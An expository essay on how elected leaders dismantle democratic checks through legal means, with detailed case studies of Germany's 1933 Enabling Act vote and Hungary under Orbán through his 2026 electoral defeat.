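# Legal routes to autocracy: elections and executive aggrandizement

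## What executive aggrandizement is and when it counts as legal

Executive aggrandizement is the process in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, without suspending democratic institutions. Usually, a leader first wins an election and a solid majority in the legislature. The majority changes the rules for appointing judges, and the leader's party fills the courts with people it trusts. Owners of newspapers and television stations who need state contracts risk losing them if their coverage is critical. The majority then redraws districts and rewrites the campaign rules to make the next election easier to win. The order varies by country, and some leaders skip a step or fail at it. The legislature votes on most of these changes, and they don't require military force.

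Political scientists and constitutional lawyers want to know how far a leader can get this way, how often the attempt fails, and whether it ever works without the threat of force. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as a case.

### Two definitions

The term "executive aggrandizement" comes from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It describes elected executives who make a series of institutional changes, each of which leaves the opposition less able to challenge what the executive wants. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that every change is either put to some kind of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. Leaders often use referendums and newly elected constitutional assemblies, but ordinary legislatures and courts work just as well once the leader's supporters control them. Bermeo uses "backsliding" more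 broadly, for any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including by soldiers.

Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, uses a stricter definition, meant to be precise enough to identify cases worldwide. A leader counts only if he weakens, or visibly tries to weaken, both horizontal and vertical accountability at roughly the same time. Horizontal accountability is the ability of courts, the legislature and oversight bodies to constrain the executive. Vertical accountability is the ability of voters and opposition parties to remove the government through fair elections. Leaders who try and fail also count under this definition. Laebens found 26 cases between 1989 and 2019.

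Requiring both conditions makes sense because a government that meets only one can still be checked. If it changes only its relations with the courts, it may be experimenting within democratic bounds, and voters who dislike the experiment can end it. If it tilts only the electoral rules, it still has to get them past independent judges. A leader who does both removes the people who could block him and the public's chance to punish him for removing them. Carlos Menem, Argentina's president in the 1990s, is a borderline case. He extended his term limit and gained influence over the judiciary, but Laebens left him out because she found too little evidence that he would attack electoral accountability. She concedes that the decision is uncertain, since Menem might have gone after the press harder had he faced fewer constraints. He would probably count under Bermeo's looser definition.

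Both definitions are limited because they centre on the executive and so exclude cases in which a legislature concentrates power. Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce (2025) argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* that even a fragmented legislature can do this, and they see this pattern in Peru.

### Coups, self-coups and stolen counts

In a military coup, officers or other state elites illegally try to oust the sitting executive. Executive aggrandizement is slow and leaves the executive in office.

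A self-coup is closer to executive aggrandizement because an elected leader also does the damage, but he suspends the legislature, courts or constitution suddenly, usually with force behind him. In Peru in 1992, Alberto Fujimori shut down congress and the courts with the army's help. Bermeo lists five self-coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy, Niger's, between 2000 and 2013. The line between self-coups and aggrandizement is not always clear. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa persuaded a new constitutional assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its lawmaking. This affected Congress much as a self-coup would have, but Bermeo classifies it as aggrandizement. Voters had elected the assembly after 82 percent approved the plan to hold it.

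Observers report less election-day fraud (stuffed ballot boxes and false counts) than they used to, but electoral misconduct as a whole has not declined. Incumbents now focus on the months and years before the vote. They pack electoral commissions, keep rivals off the ballot, hamper registration or spend public money on their own campaigns, and they rarely break the law in any obvious way. Bermeo treats this "strategic manipulation" as a separate kind of backsliding that often accompanies aggrandizement. Laebens's definition of aggrandizement requires an attack on vertical accountability, so it includes much of this manipulation.

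### Real elections, unfair contests

A country in which aggrandizement has gone far often still holds elections that the opposition could win. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named this kind of regime "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002, and their book *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) defines it in detail. Elections are real and opposition parties contest them seriously, but the incumbent's abuse of state power makes the contest unfair. The opposition still has a viable legal path to executive power, which it lacks under full authoritarianism, but the regime is not a democracy because the incumbent's abuses violate at least one of three conditions: free elections, broad civil liberties, and a reasonably level playing field.

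The playing field matters most for the question of legality. Every incumbent enjoys some advantage, so Levitsky and Way call the field uneven only when state institutions are widely abused for partisan ends, the incumbent is systematically favoured, and the opposition's ability to organize and compete is seriously handicapped. A government can meet this standard without closing a newspaper or falsifying a ballot. It may be enough that friends of the ruling party own the television stations. Levitsky and Way's original 2002 definition, quoted in the Journal of Democracy, required incumbents to violate democratic rules constantly. The later version leaves room for a regime that mostly keeps to the rules and is still undemocratic.

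In "legal repression", officials use tax, libel or defamation law to punish opponents. They may apply the law correctly in each case, but they choose their targets for partisan reasons. Independent newspapers in Croatia had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997.

The number of regimes of this type has stayed fairly steady. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) counted 35 in 1990–95 and 32 in 2019, and wrote that some recent ones arose in countries with strong democratic institutions.

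Laebens calls the outcome of a successful attempt "incumbent takeover", meaning that the aggrandizing leader stays in power and institutions can no longer be expected to remove him. This judgement reflects expectations at a given date and can turn out wrong. She coded Hungary under Viktor Orbán as a takeover in 2023, but he lost power in the 2026 election.

### Autocratic legalism

Autocratic legalism is the use of laws and constitutional amendments to dismantle the legal limits on a government. Javier Corrales first applied the phrase to Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, and Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, developed it into a general account, with Hungary as her main case. She distinguishes legalism, which requires only that a law be passed by the correct procedure, from constitutionalism, which also requires that its content respect rights and keep power limited. A leader with enough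 votes can meet the first standard indefinitely while passing laws that violate the second.

How far a leader can expand his power legally depends on how much support he has in the legislature and among voters. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes. A leader with a strong, disciplined party passes what he wants through the legislature. One who has popular support but no such party bypasses the legislature with a referendum. The third route is to act alone and bypass the other branches. The legislative route is the most common in the paper's fifteen case studies, and it offers the best legal cover because an elected body that still includes the opposition approves every step. Early steps also look dull, since they may be changes to party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, or a harmful clause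 in a long, otherwise harmless bill.

Courts are the usual early target. Scholars speak of capture when a ruling party gains control of a formally independent institution, usually through appointments, rules or money, while its outward form stays the same.

Legal means may not be enough to take a leader all the way to autocracy, however. Scheppele observes that in Russia and Venezuela the pretence of constitutional government lasted a bit more than a decade before the force behind it became openly visible. A coercive backstop is the ability and readiness to use arrest, violence or emergency force when legal means stop working. Leaders also risk defection, which occurs when allies such as coalition partners, successors, judges or security chiefs withdraw their support. Orbán faced a mild form of defection in his first government of 1998–2002, when his coalition partners would not back his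 more radical plans. Correa faced a worse form when the successor he had supported turned against him.

### Three grades of legality

Taking power "legally" can mean very different things. Sorting individual acts, rather than leaders or whole regimes, into three grades helps separate these meanings.

The strongest claim to legality is that an act is *valid before an independent court*, meaning that judges whom the leader did not choose and cannot remove would uphold it. Orbán's early constitutional changes come close to this standard. Hungary's constitution allowed parliament to amend it with a single two-thirds vote, his party held two-thirds of the seats, and by Scheppele's account he took three years to capture the constitutional court. This classification rests on the amendment rule and the timing, not on a ruling that upheld the whole programme.

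An act may also be *valid only because a captured court has upheld it*. When Hungary's constitutional court reviewed a statute after those three years, its judges owed their seats to the party that had written it. The statute may have been unobjectionable, but a ruling in its favour was no longer much evidence that it was constitutional.

Some acts are *unlawful but unpunished*. The law forbids them, or requires something the government fails to do, and nobody with the power to enforce it does so. Corrales includes this under the "non-use" of law in his account of Chávez, whose government did not enforce rules that stood in its way.

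The grade of a later act often depends on an earlier one. If a leader can pack the court by a procedure that independent judges would accept, everything he does afterwards can be formally valid, even if independent judges might not have upheld it. A count of formally valid steps is therefore of little use unless it also records when the leader gained control of the court. Selective prosecution is hard to grade under this scheme. When Vladimir Putin's government jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky on tax charges after he began to finance opposition groups in 2003, the main question was why prosecutors had picked him, which a judge would not consider by looking only at the tax file.

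### Telling a reform from a power grab

Whether a reform was legally enacted doesn't settle whether it is a power grab, because the same reform can correct a democratic flaw in one setting and concentrate power in another. Democracies often change their election and media laws, and the institutions under attack may themselves be undemocratic. In Turkey, for example, several measures that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed reduced the power of unelected military and civilian elites, and even critics acknowledged that these measures were partly democratizing.

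Court enlargement is the standard example of a change that is hard to classify. Erdoğan, and Orbán a year later, added judges to their constitutional courts while widening the courts' jurisdiction, in Hungary by letting individuals petition over violations of their rights. Since more cases require more judges, the additions could have been court packing or overdue support for a busy court. Scheppele thinks the confusion was useful to both men. She also describes a favourite defence, which is to cite a respectable democracy that has the same rule. The United States lets politicians draw district lines for partisan gain, and Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15 percent either side of the average, but each country has other rules that contain the damage. A government that copies both rules without the safeguards can use them to steal an election and defend every clause by citing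 a foreign precedent.

Lawyers have proposed tests for when packing a court is legitimate. Kosař and Šipulová (2022), in *Comparative Court Packing*, borrow the structure of just-war theory. They argue that a government needs a legitimate aim and must also pack the court in a legitimate way, under procedural demands that grow stricter as the risks rise. Daly (2022), in *“Good” Court-Packing?*, proposes examining the country's democratic context, the government's stated purpose, whether a milder reform would do, how open the process is, and the risk that the next government will retaliate in kind. He offers Argentina as a warning about that last risk. After elected government returned in 1983, there was a fair case for remaking a supreme court that dated from authoritarian rule, but the well-meant packing set a precedent that later presidents abused.

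The trouble with Daly's framework is its use of democratic context. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *“Good” Court-Packing Interrogated* objects that people need its criteria precisely when they disagree about whether democracy is in danger and from whom, but the framework asks them to settle that first. A second reply on the same blog, *Court-Packing and Democratic Context*, argues that in a backsliding country the five dimensions either leave the answer open or determine it in advance.

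That objection seems right for single reforms. Laebens's definition partly avoids it by requiring a pattern. One enlarged court proves little, but an enlarged court combined with harassment of journalists and a compliant election commission is hard to explain as routine administration. However, by the time the pattern is clear, the leader has already taken several steps, and someone still has to judge whether each institution got weaker.

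### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are best for showing which step came first, who voted for it, and which court could still have stopped it. Counts of attempts give a success rate if they include failures. The main source for change over time across many countries is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that rates countries' institutions using experts' answers. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections and limits on the executive into a score from 0 to 1. Formal models, which work out mathematically what people with given aims would do, are good for explaining why a population that wants to stop a leader may fail to. Survey experiments test whether voters will abandon a candidate they otherwise like because he behaves undemocratically. Studies of media ownership, state contracts and public jobs can measure pressure that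 involves no change in the law.

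## Germany 1933: the documentary record of a legal seizure of power

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. By August 1934 Hitler had banned every party but his own, taken over the presidency and received a personal oath from the army. Nearly every step in between took the form of a decree, a statute or a vote. The minutes of the cabinet and of the Catholic Centre Party survive, so historians can compare these legal acts with what ministers and deputies were planning at the time.

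### Rule by decree before Hitler

The Weimar constitution of 1919 gave lawmaking to an elected parliament, the Reichstag. A second chamber, the Reichsrat, represented the governments of the German states. Article 48 let the president issue emergency decrees when public order was in danger. From 1930 chancellors who lacked a majority governed through these decrees. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, reports that the Reichstag passed 98 statutes in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932.

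Parliament had also handed over its powers before. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts six enabling acts, statutes that let the government make law by itself, between 1919 and 1923. An independent court would accept most of this as valid, since the constitution provided for emergency decrees and the Reichstag could revoke them.

The first serious breach came in Prussia, which held about three-fifths of the country's population. Otto Braun's Social Democrat-led coalition had lost its majority there in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker government. On 20 July Chancellor Franz von Papen removed it under Article 48 and took charge as Reich commissioner. In October an independent court ruled that the Reich could run Prussia's administration temporarily, but that a commissioner who answered to the Reich could not cast Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat.

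An independent court had upheld part of the July 1932 takeover of Prussia but left the state's Reichsrat votes with Braun's ministers. One week after Hitler's appointment, Hindenburg signed a decree that gave those votes to Papen. The ministers sued the next day but dropped the case when they resigned in late March, so the February decree, though unlawful, was never struck down.

### Appointed without a majority

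Hitler's party, the NSDAP, never won a majority in a free election, though it is often claimed that it did. It won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932 and 33.1 percent in November, which gave it 196 of 584 seats. President Hindenburg then appointed Hitler chancellor in a coalition with the conservative German National People's Party (DNVP), which had 51 seats. National Socialists held a minority of the cabinet posts. The appointment itself was lawful because the constitution let the president choose the chancellor.

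Hitler had been open about using the constitution to replace it. At a treason trial in 1930, he testified that the constitution prescribed only the methods, not the goal, and that his party would seek majorities and then remake the state.

The cabinet discussed an enabling act on its first afternoon. According to the minutes in Morsey's collection, the DNVP leader Alfred Hugenberg wanted to suppress the Communist Party (KPD) first, because the act would not otherwise get a two-thirds majority. Hitler objected that a ban might set off a general strike and preferred a new election. The next day he promised his ministers that this election would be the last. The cabinet had therefore agreed to end parliamentary government four weeks before the Reichstag fire, which it then used as the excuse.

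### The fire decree and the March election

An arsonist burned the Reichstag building on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". The articles protected personal liberty, the home, private correspondence, free speech, assembly, association and property. The decree also let the Reich take over a state's powers if the state failed to keep order. The government never lifted the decree, which Morsey regards as the real constitution of the Third Reich.

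Article 48 listed exactly those seven articles as ones the president could suspend, so an independent court might well have upheld the decree's text. But much of what the government did with it was unlawful and went unpunished. The government arrested elected Communist deputies, and in early March it sent commissioners into nine states that National Socialists did not yet control. *Law against the Rule of Law* (Ermakoff 2020) calls this pattern a "conjunctural" use of law, in which an office holder uses existing statutes to weaken rivals, undermine checks on power and restrict civil freedoms.

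When the election took place on 5 March, Communists were under arrest and the government controlled the radio. Economists have since linked that control of radio to extra Nazi votes. The election itself was legal, but the government broke the law in its campaign. The NSDAP still fell short of a majority, with 43.9 percent of the vote and 288 of 647 seats. The DNVP's list added 8.0 percent and 52 seats. The Social Democrats (SPD) won 18.3 percent and 120 seats, the KPD 12.3 percent and 81, and the Centre 11.2 percent and 73. The coalition's 340 seats were enough to pass ordinary laws but not to change the constitution.

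### The two-thirds requirement

The Enabling Act needed a constitutional majority because it went far beyond its predecessors. The 1923 acts had let the government issue ordinances, but the 1933 Act let the cabinet pass full statutes, including budgets, and those statutes could depart from the constitution. It also removed parliament's say over treaties. On paper, cabinet laws could not affect the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions, the president's powers were to stay as they were, and the Act would expire on 1 April 1937 or when another government replaced "the present" one.

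Article 76 required two-thirds of all elected deputies to be present for a vote on a constitutional amendment, and two-thirds of those present to vote yes. With 647 deputies, at least 432 had to attend.

On 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the cabinet that the number of votes needed for a two-thirds majority would fall to 378 if the Communists were not counted. He preferred to let them formally keep their seats. He had already joked in a speech that "more useful work" in concentration camps would keep them from attending.

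The greater danger was a boycott. If the SPD and the Centre had both stayed away, only 372 deputies would have attended. The coalition therefore changed the Reichstag's rules of procedure just before the debate. The new rule allowed the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, to exclude deputies who were absent without leave, and counted anyone he could exclude as present. Schneider calls this a plain violation of Article 76, but only the SPD spoke against it. The rule change made no difference to the outcome, because 538 deputies attended.

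The vote on 23 March was 444 to 94. All the votes against came from the SPD, whose other 26 deputies were in custody or had fled. Göring announced that the Reichstag had 566 legal members and that 252 votes would have been enough, which the Nazis could have reached alone. As Schneider shows, he had wrongly left the Communists out of the membership count and had taken two-thirds of the minimum attendance instead of the actual attendance. The correct threshold was 359.

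The seat totals also show what difference the deputies' absence made. The last row below assumes that all 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party, the Centre's sister party, were present.

| Case | Deputies voting | Yes votes needed | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes by 85 |
| All 647 attend; SPD and KPD vote no | 647 | 432 | 446 | Passes by 14 |
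| All 647 attend; the Centre also votes no | 647 | 432 | 373 | Fails by 59 |
| Actual attendance; SPD and Centre vote no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes by 13 |
| Actual attendance; SPD, Centre and Bavarians vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails by 6 |

If the middle parties all voted yes, the Act would have passed even with every Communist and Social Democrat present. In a full house, the Centre could have blocked it alone, but with 107 opponents missing, it needed its Bavarian allies to do so. German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives the coalition's shortfall as 31 votes once the Communists were gone. The seat totals give a shortfall of 38 if every other deputy attended, or 19 at the actual attendance.

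### Why the Centre Party voted yes

Seventy-two of the Centre's 73 deputies voted for the Act, and the other was absent. Fear is the simplest explanation. Armed SA and SS men, the Nazi paramilitaries, stood inside and outside the chamber, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers*. On 7 March Göring had suggested telling the Centre that all its civil servants would lose their posts if it refused. The Centre deputy Eugen Bolz wrote to his wife on 21 March that whatever the party did would be disastrous, and the next day that its predicament would probably bring it to agree.

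The Centre Party's leaders also believed they were getting concessions. On 22 March the party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, asked Hitler to keep the president involved in lawmaking, to set up a committee that would follow the government's work, and to leave schools and the churches out of the Enabling Act. Hitler reassured him, but only orally. The former chancellor Heinrich Brüning later recalled that Hitler had also promised a letter about restoring the liberties suspended in February. The letter never came. Schneider thinks this bargaining took place in the three-hour recess after Hitler's speech, because the second and third readings together took about four minutes.

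Ermakoff's book *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) argues that neither fear nor false promises can explain the vote for the Enabling Act. Members of a threatened group may still refuse if they expect one another to hold firm. In his account, most deputies were unsure what to do and did not want to stand apart from their colleagues, so they watched one another for signs. When respected figures leaned towards yes or kept quiet, the rest concluded that the party would accept the Act and went along. A group can reach near-unanimity this way even if many of its members would have voted no had their colleagues seemed opposed.

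All 94 SPD deputies who attended voted against the Enabling Act, though they were in at least as much danger as the Centre deputies who voted for it. This suggests that fear alone does not explain the Centre's votes, but the comparison is limited because Centre deputies had reason to think that voting yes would keep them safe. Social Democrats could not protect themselves that way, since Hitler had told Kaas that he meant to destroy the "Marxists".

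One detail in the minutes does fit Ermakoff's account well. On 20 March, after hearing a report on the muzzling of the press, the Centre's deputies postponed their political discussion until further notice. They gave up three days when they might have learned how many of them wanted to refuse. Fear and Hitler's promises probably explain why voting yes looked tempting, but Ermakoff's mechanism better explains why a divided party voted as one.

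### Was the Act valid?

Jurists have argued over both the content of the Act and the way it passed. The content was lawful by the prevailing view among Weimar jurists. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator, held that Article 76 allowed any change, even to democracy itself. The legal theorist Carl Schmitt had taken the minority view in 1928, writing that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy its identity.

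The procedure is harder to defend because keeping out the 81 Communist deputies was illegal. Even the Nazi lawyer Hans Frank later called it absolutely unconstitutional. Schneider doubts that lawyers in 1933 would have considered the vote void for this reason, since they would have asked only whether two-thirds of the elected deputies were present. He also thinks the SPD's vote against the act shows that deputies could still choose, and that a deputy's vote remains valid even if he was deceived.

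Schneider's own objection concerns the Reichsrat, which approved the Act without debate that evening. A constitutional change needed a two-thirds majority there as well, so 23 votes could have blocked it. Reich commissioners controlled Prussia's 13 government votes and Saxony's 7, but under the October 1932 ruling commissioners could not represent a state. Schneider could not establish whether other votes had the same flaw. Since the government had put commissioners into eight more states, it seems likely that at least three did, which would bring the total to 23.

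After the war the courts reached different answers:

- A French military tribunal ruled in January 1947 that the Act came from an illegally composed parliament.
- A court in Tübingen accepted that ruling three months later, but kept laws made under the Act in force as customary law.
- West Germany's Federal Court of Justice left the question of Weimar legality open in 1952. It held that a successful revolution creates its own valid law.

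An article in the journal Justice describes how the Nazi regime's jurists had to present the takeover as a revolutionary break while also defending it as legal. One of them, Ernst Rudolf Huber, wrote in 1939 that the Weimar constitution had been dead from the moment Hitler was appointed. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher called the Enabling Act a "pseudo-parliamentary legalization" of dictatorship.

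On this evidence, the Enabling Act was unlawful, mainly because of the Reichsrat, and like other unlawful steps it went unpunished. Its illegality is less clear than that of the Communists' exclusion, and a court that followed Anschütz and considered only the Reichstag might have upheld the Act.

### From the party ban to the army's oath

Hitler told the Reichstag that he would need the Enabling Act in only a limited number of cases. His cabinet passed 218 laws in 1933 and 190 in 1934. The Reichstag passed seven more before the regime ended, two of which extended the Act.

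The government did not keep to the promised limits. On 31 March 1933 a cabinet law cancelled the Communists' seats, which gave their exclusion a legal basis only a week after the vote on the Enabling Act. Police suppressed the SPD in June, and on 14 July another cabinet law made the NSDAP the only legal party. A one-party Reichstag was hardly the institution that the Act protected, so the ban broke the Act's terms. Hugenberg had left the cabinet in June, which raised the question of whether "the present" government still existed. Jurists decided that it did as long as Hitler was chancellor.

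By January 1934 the Reichstag consisted of Nazis and deputies who sat as their guests, and it passed a statute that let the cabinet make new constitutional law. On 1 August, as Hindenburg lay dying, the cabinet used that power to merge the presidency with the chancellorship. The merger's legal validity depended on a captured parliament, much as some acts are valid only because a captured court has upheld them. The published law carried Papen's signature, though he later insisted that he had never signed it.

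Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934. The same day the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, had the armed forces swear unconditional obedience to Hitler by name. The oath had no basis in law until a statute prescribed it on 20 August, but no one with the power to object did so.

### What violence added

Waldhoff, in *Verfassungsgeschichte*, lists the legal steps of the takeover alongside SA terror "from below", detention without trial and the first concentration camps. The violence directly affected the votes. It removed 107 opponents from the Reichstag, and control of the police in the states helped the government secure the Reichsrat. Violence was also the obvious alternative if the Centre rejected the promises it was offered. In June and July 1934 Hitler had dozens of rivals murdered, including the leadership of the SA, and the cabinet afterwards declared the killings lawful in a single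 sentence.

The Nazis used violence against people who would have voted no, but the legal form of their takeover also mattered because it reassured people who had the means to stop it. Arnold Brecht, a senior official who represented Braun's government, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open putsch. But they saw no choice but to obey a lawfully appointed chancellor and a law passed by the Reichstag. In 1942 Hitler similarly said that he had come to power legally to avoid trouble with the army.

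The documents prove that a parliament can give away its lawmaking power in one afternoon, by a recorded vote, to a man who had made no secret of his plans to end parliamentary government. They can't show how often such attempts succeed, or whether the Enabling Act would have passed without the arrests, because there was no vote under peaceful conditions to compare it with. Germany also had six million unemployed, had been governed by decree for three years, and had a president who kept signing the decrees.

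Germany is also an awkward example of executive aggrandizement because the seizure of power was so fast. Hitler's government suspended basic rights within a month and held every lawmaking power within two, which is closer to a self-coup carried out through statutes. The case is good evidence that legal form can keep officials and soldiers from resisting, but it provides little evidence about whether a slow and peaceful route can also lead to autocracy.

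## Hungary 2010–2026: one-party rule by constitutional majority and its defeat

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for sixteen years without banning a rival party, closing parliament or cancelling an election, and he gave up office within a month of losing one. His rule is therefore better evidence about the slow route to autocracy than the two-month seizure of power in Germany.

### How 53 percent of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

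In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP), won 52.7 percent of the list vote and 263 of 386 seats, five more than a two-thirds majority required. They won under an election law that dated from 1989 and that Orbán's government had not written. It filled 176 seats from single-member districts and 210 from party lists. The governing Socialists had collapsed and Fidesz's other opponents were split, so Fidesz won 173 of the districts. The list seats favoured parties that had lost in the districts, but Fidesz still won 90 of them.

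Two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change rules that would have blocked it, and almost every later step was formally valid. An earlier government with a two-thirds majority had tried to guard against this in 1995 by adding a clause to the constitution that required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution. But a two-thirds vote could still repeal that clause, and Fidesz did so in July 2010.

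### The changes in order

Fidesz began with the constitutional court. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the judges, so a government needed some opposition support. In July 2010 Fidesz changed the committee to reflect each party's share of seats, which let it nominate judges alone and then elect them with its own two-thirds majority. In October the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay, and parliament responded by removing the court's power to review most budget and tax laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen.

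Next, a new law cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62 from January 2012, which removed about one judge in ten, including many court presidents. The constitutional court, which Fidesz did not yet fully control, struck the rule down in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice found that November that it was unlawful age discrimination. Parliament then softened the rule, but many of the court presidents never got their posts back because other people now held them.

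Parliament passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44 in April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the draft. No opposition party voted for it, and the government held no referendum. When the constitution took effect in January 2012, the Supreme Court got a new name and its president, who had criticized the judicial changes, lost his post three and a half years early. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that his removal had violated his rights.

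The constitution left large areas of policy to "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of the deputies present can change. Kim Lane Scheppele, who developed the idea of autocratic legalism, counts almost fifty of them in her interview with Gultasli, *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, and they extend even to social welfare policy. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015 and regained it only in 2018, but these laws stayed in force because the opposition was far short of the votes to repeal them.

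Fidesz also gave its appointees terms of six, nine or twelve years, so that they would stay in office after the party lost an election. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele 2026) explains how some of them could have forced a later government into a new election every spring. A three-member Fiscal Council has to consent to the budget, and the president can dissolve parliament if it has not passed one by 31 March. Two Orbán appointees on the council could therefore have blocked the budget, and a friendly president could then have dissolved parliament.

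The government brought most of the media under its influence through regulation and ownership. In 2010 it set up a Media Council, whose five members parliament elects to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz filled all five seats. In 2018 owners friendly to the government donated more than 400 outlets to one foundation, known as KESMA. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance, and the constitutional court upheld the exemption in 2020. Fidesz had chosen all the judges by then, so this is a clear case of an act that was valid only because a captured court upheld it. Human Rights Watch estimates in *Hungary* (2026) that about 80 percent of the media came under direct or indirect government control.

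In its last years the government moved 21 universities and other public institutions into private foundations run by its political allies. As Scheppele notes, this put them beyond freedom-of-information requests and public audits. A new government would not control them either.

Orbán had ruled partly by decree since March 2020, first because of the pandemic and from 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch found that many of the decrees had nothing to do with either emergency. One of these, issued in February 2026, ordered courts to end lawsuits that towns had brought against a levy on their revenue, on the grounds that collecting the levy was merely a "technical process".

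The Sovereignty Protection Office, created in 2023, could investigate journalists, academics and civic groups that it suspected of serving foreign interests. It could subject critics to intrusive investigations and accuse them publicly, but many of its reports were difficult to challenge in court because they were not legally binding decisions.

### The electoral arithmetic

Fidesz rewrote the election law in 2011. Parliament now has 199 seats, with 106 from districts where the leading candidate wins in a single round and 93 from national lists. A losing candidate's votes are added to the party's list total to compensate smaller parties. The law also gives the winner's party a bonus, which the German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* calls "winner compensation". If one candidate beats another by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's party adds 15,000 votes to its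 list total, and the winner's party adds the margin of 5,000 although it has already won the seat.

In 2014 Fidesz won 44.9 percent of the list vote. A proportional result would have given it 89 seats, but it got 133, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. All of the extra seats came from the districts, where the left and the far-right party Jobbik split the opposition vote. Fidesz took 96 of the 106 districts, about 48 more than its proportional share. It won 37 list seats, about five below its share. Winner compensation supplied roughly six of those 37, so without it Fidesz would have missed the constitutional majority.

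| Election | Winner | List vote | Seats | Needed for two-thirds | Seat share minus vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz–KDNP | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 258 | 15 points |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 133 | 22 points |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 133 | 18 points |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 133 | 14 points |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 133 | 18 points |

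The 2026 figures come from Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz won 38.6 percent of the vote and 52 seats. A proportional system would have given it about 77 seats and the winning party, Tisza, about 106, enough for Tisza to govern but far too few to amend the constitution. Orbán's election law therefore gave Tisza the seats it needed to dismantle his system.

### Why Tisza won the votes

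Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz for about twenty years. He publicly broke with the party in February 2024, when Hungary's president resigned for pardoning a man who had helped cover up child sexual abuse.

Opposition unity alone can't explain Orbán's defeat in 2026. In 2022 six opposition parties agreed on a single candidate in each district, and Orbán still won with 54 percent of the vote. Four years later Fidesz's share was about 15 points lower, and turnout had risen from just under 70 percent to 79.56 percent.

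Scheppele (2026) recounts in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. Earlier challengers had rarely campaigned there. By her figures, some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some urban ones up to 90,000, so rural votes counted for more. On election night Tisza led in 93 districts, compared with the 88 Orbán won in 2022.

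Borbáth argues in *Explaining Tisza's Hungarian breakthrough* that neither anger at the government nor Magyar's personal appeal was enough. Tisza also needed complaints shared across party lines, such as corruption and failing services, and an organization that ordinary supporters could join. It built that organization from local groups called "Tisza islands", which resembled the civic circles that Fidesz set up after its 2002 defeat.

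Expectations also changed. In *The collapse of a patronal system*, Priebus describes a cascade that began with Magyar's defection, as voters and members of the elite came to believe that he might win. This belief matters a great deal in a village where the mayor can withhold benefits from people who vote against Fidesz. Villagers have good reason to comply if they expect Fidesz to stay in power, and a crowded rally gives them reason to doubt that it will. The Centre Party's deputies watched one another in a similar way in 1933, but what they saw persuaded them to give in.

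The weak economy, the scandals and Magyar's tours all reached the same voters in the same two years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Accounts that stress his campaign were also written after it had succeeded, and may overstate its effect.

### Why the system did not protect Orbán

The contest was unequal up to election day. In OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), Eoghan Murphy, who led the observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists several distortions. The ruling party used government messaging for its campaign and benefited from the removal of spending limits. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026) adds that a 2022 amendment denied delegates from parties outside parliament, including Tisza, a vote on election commissions. But the observers also found confidence in the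 accuracy of the voter register inside the country. Orbán's advantages lay mostly in the campaign, and a large enough lead could overcome them.

Orbán's control of the media was less useful than it looked. Government-friendly channels gave Magyar no airtime, so he relied on rallies and social media. The security services infiltrated his campaign, according to Scheppele. Prosecutors tried to charge him with throwing a man's phone into the Danube, but the European Parliament, where he held a seat, refused to lift his immunity.

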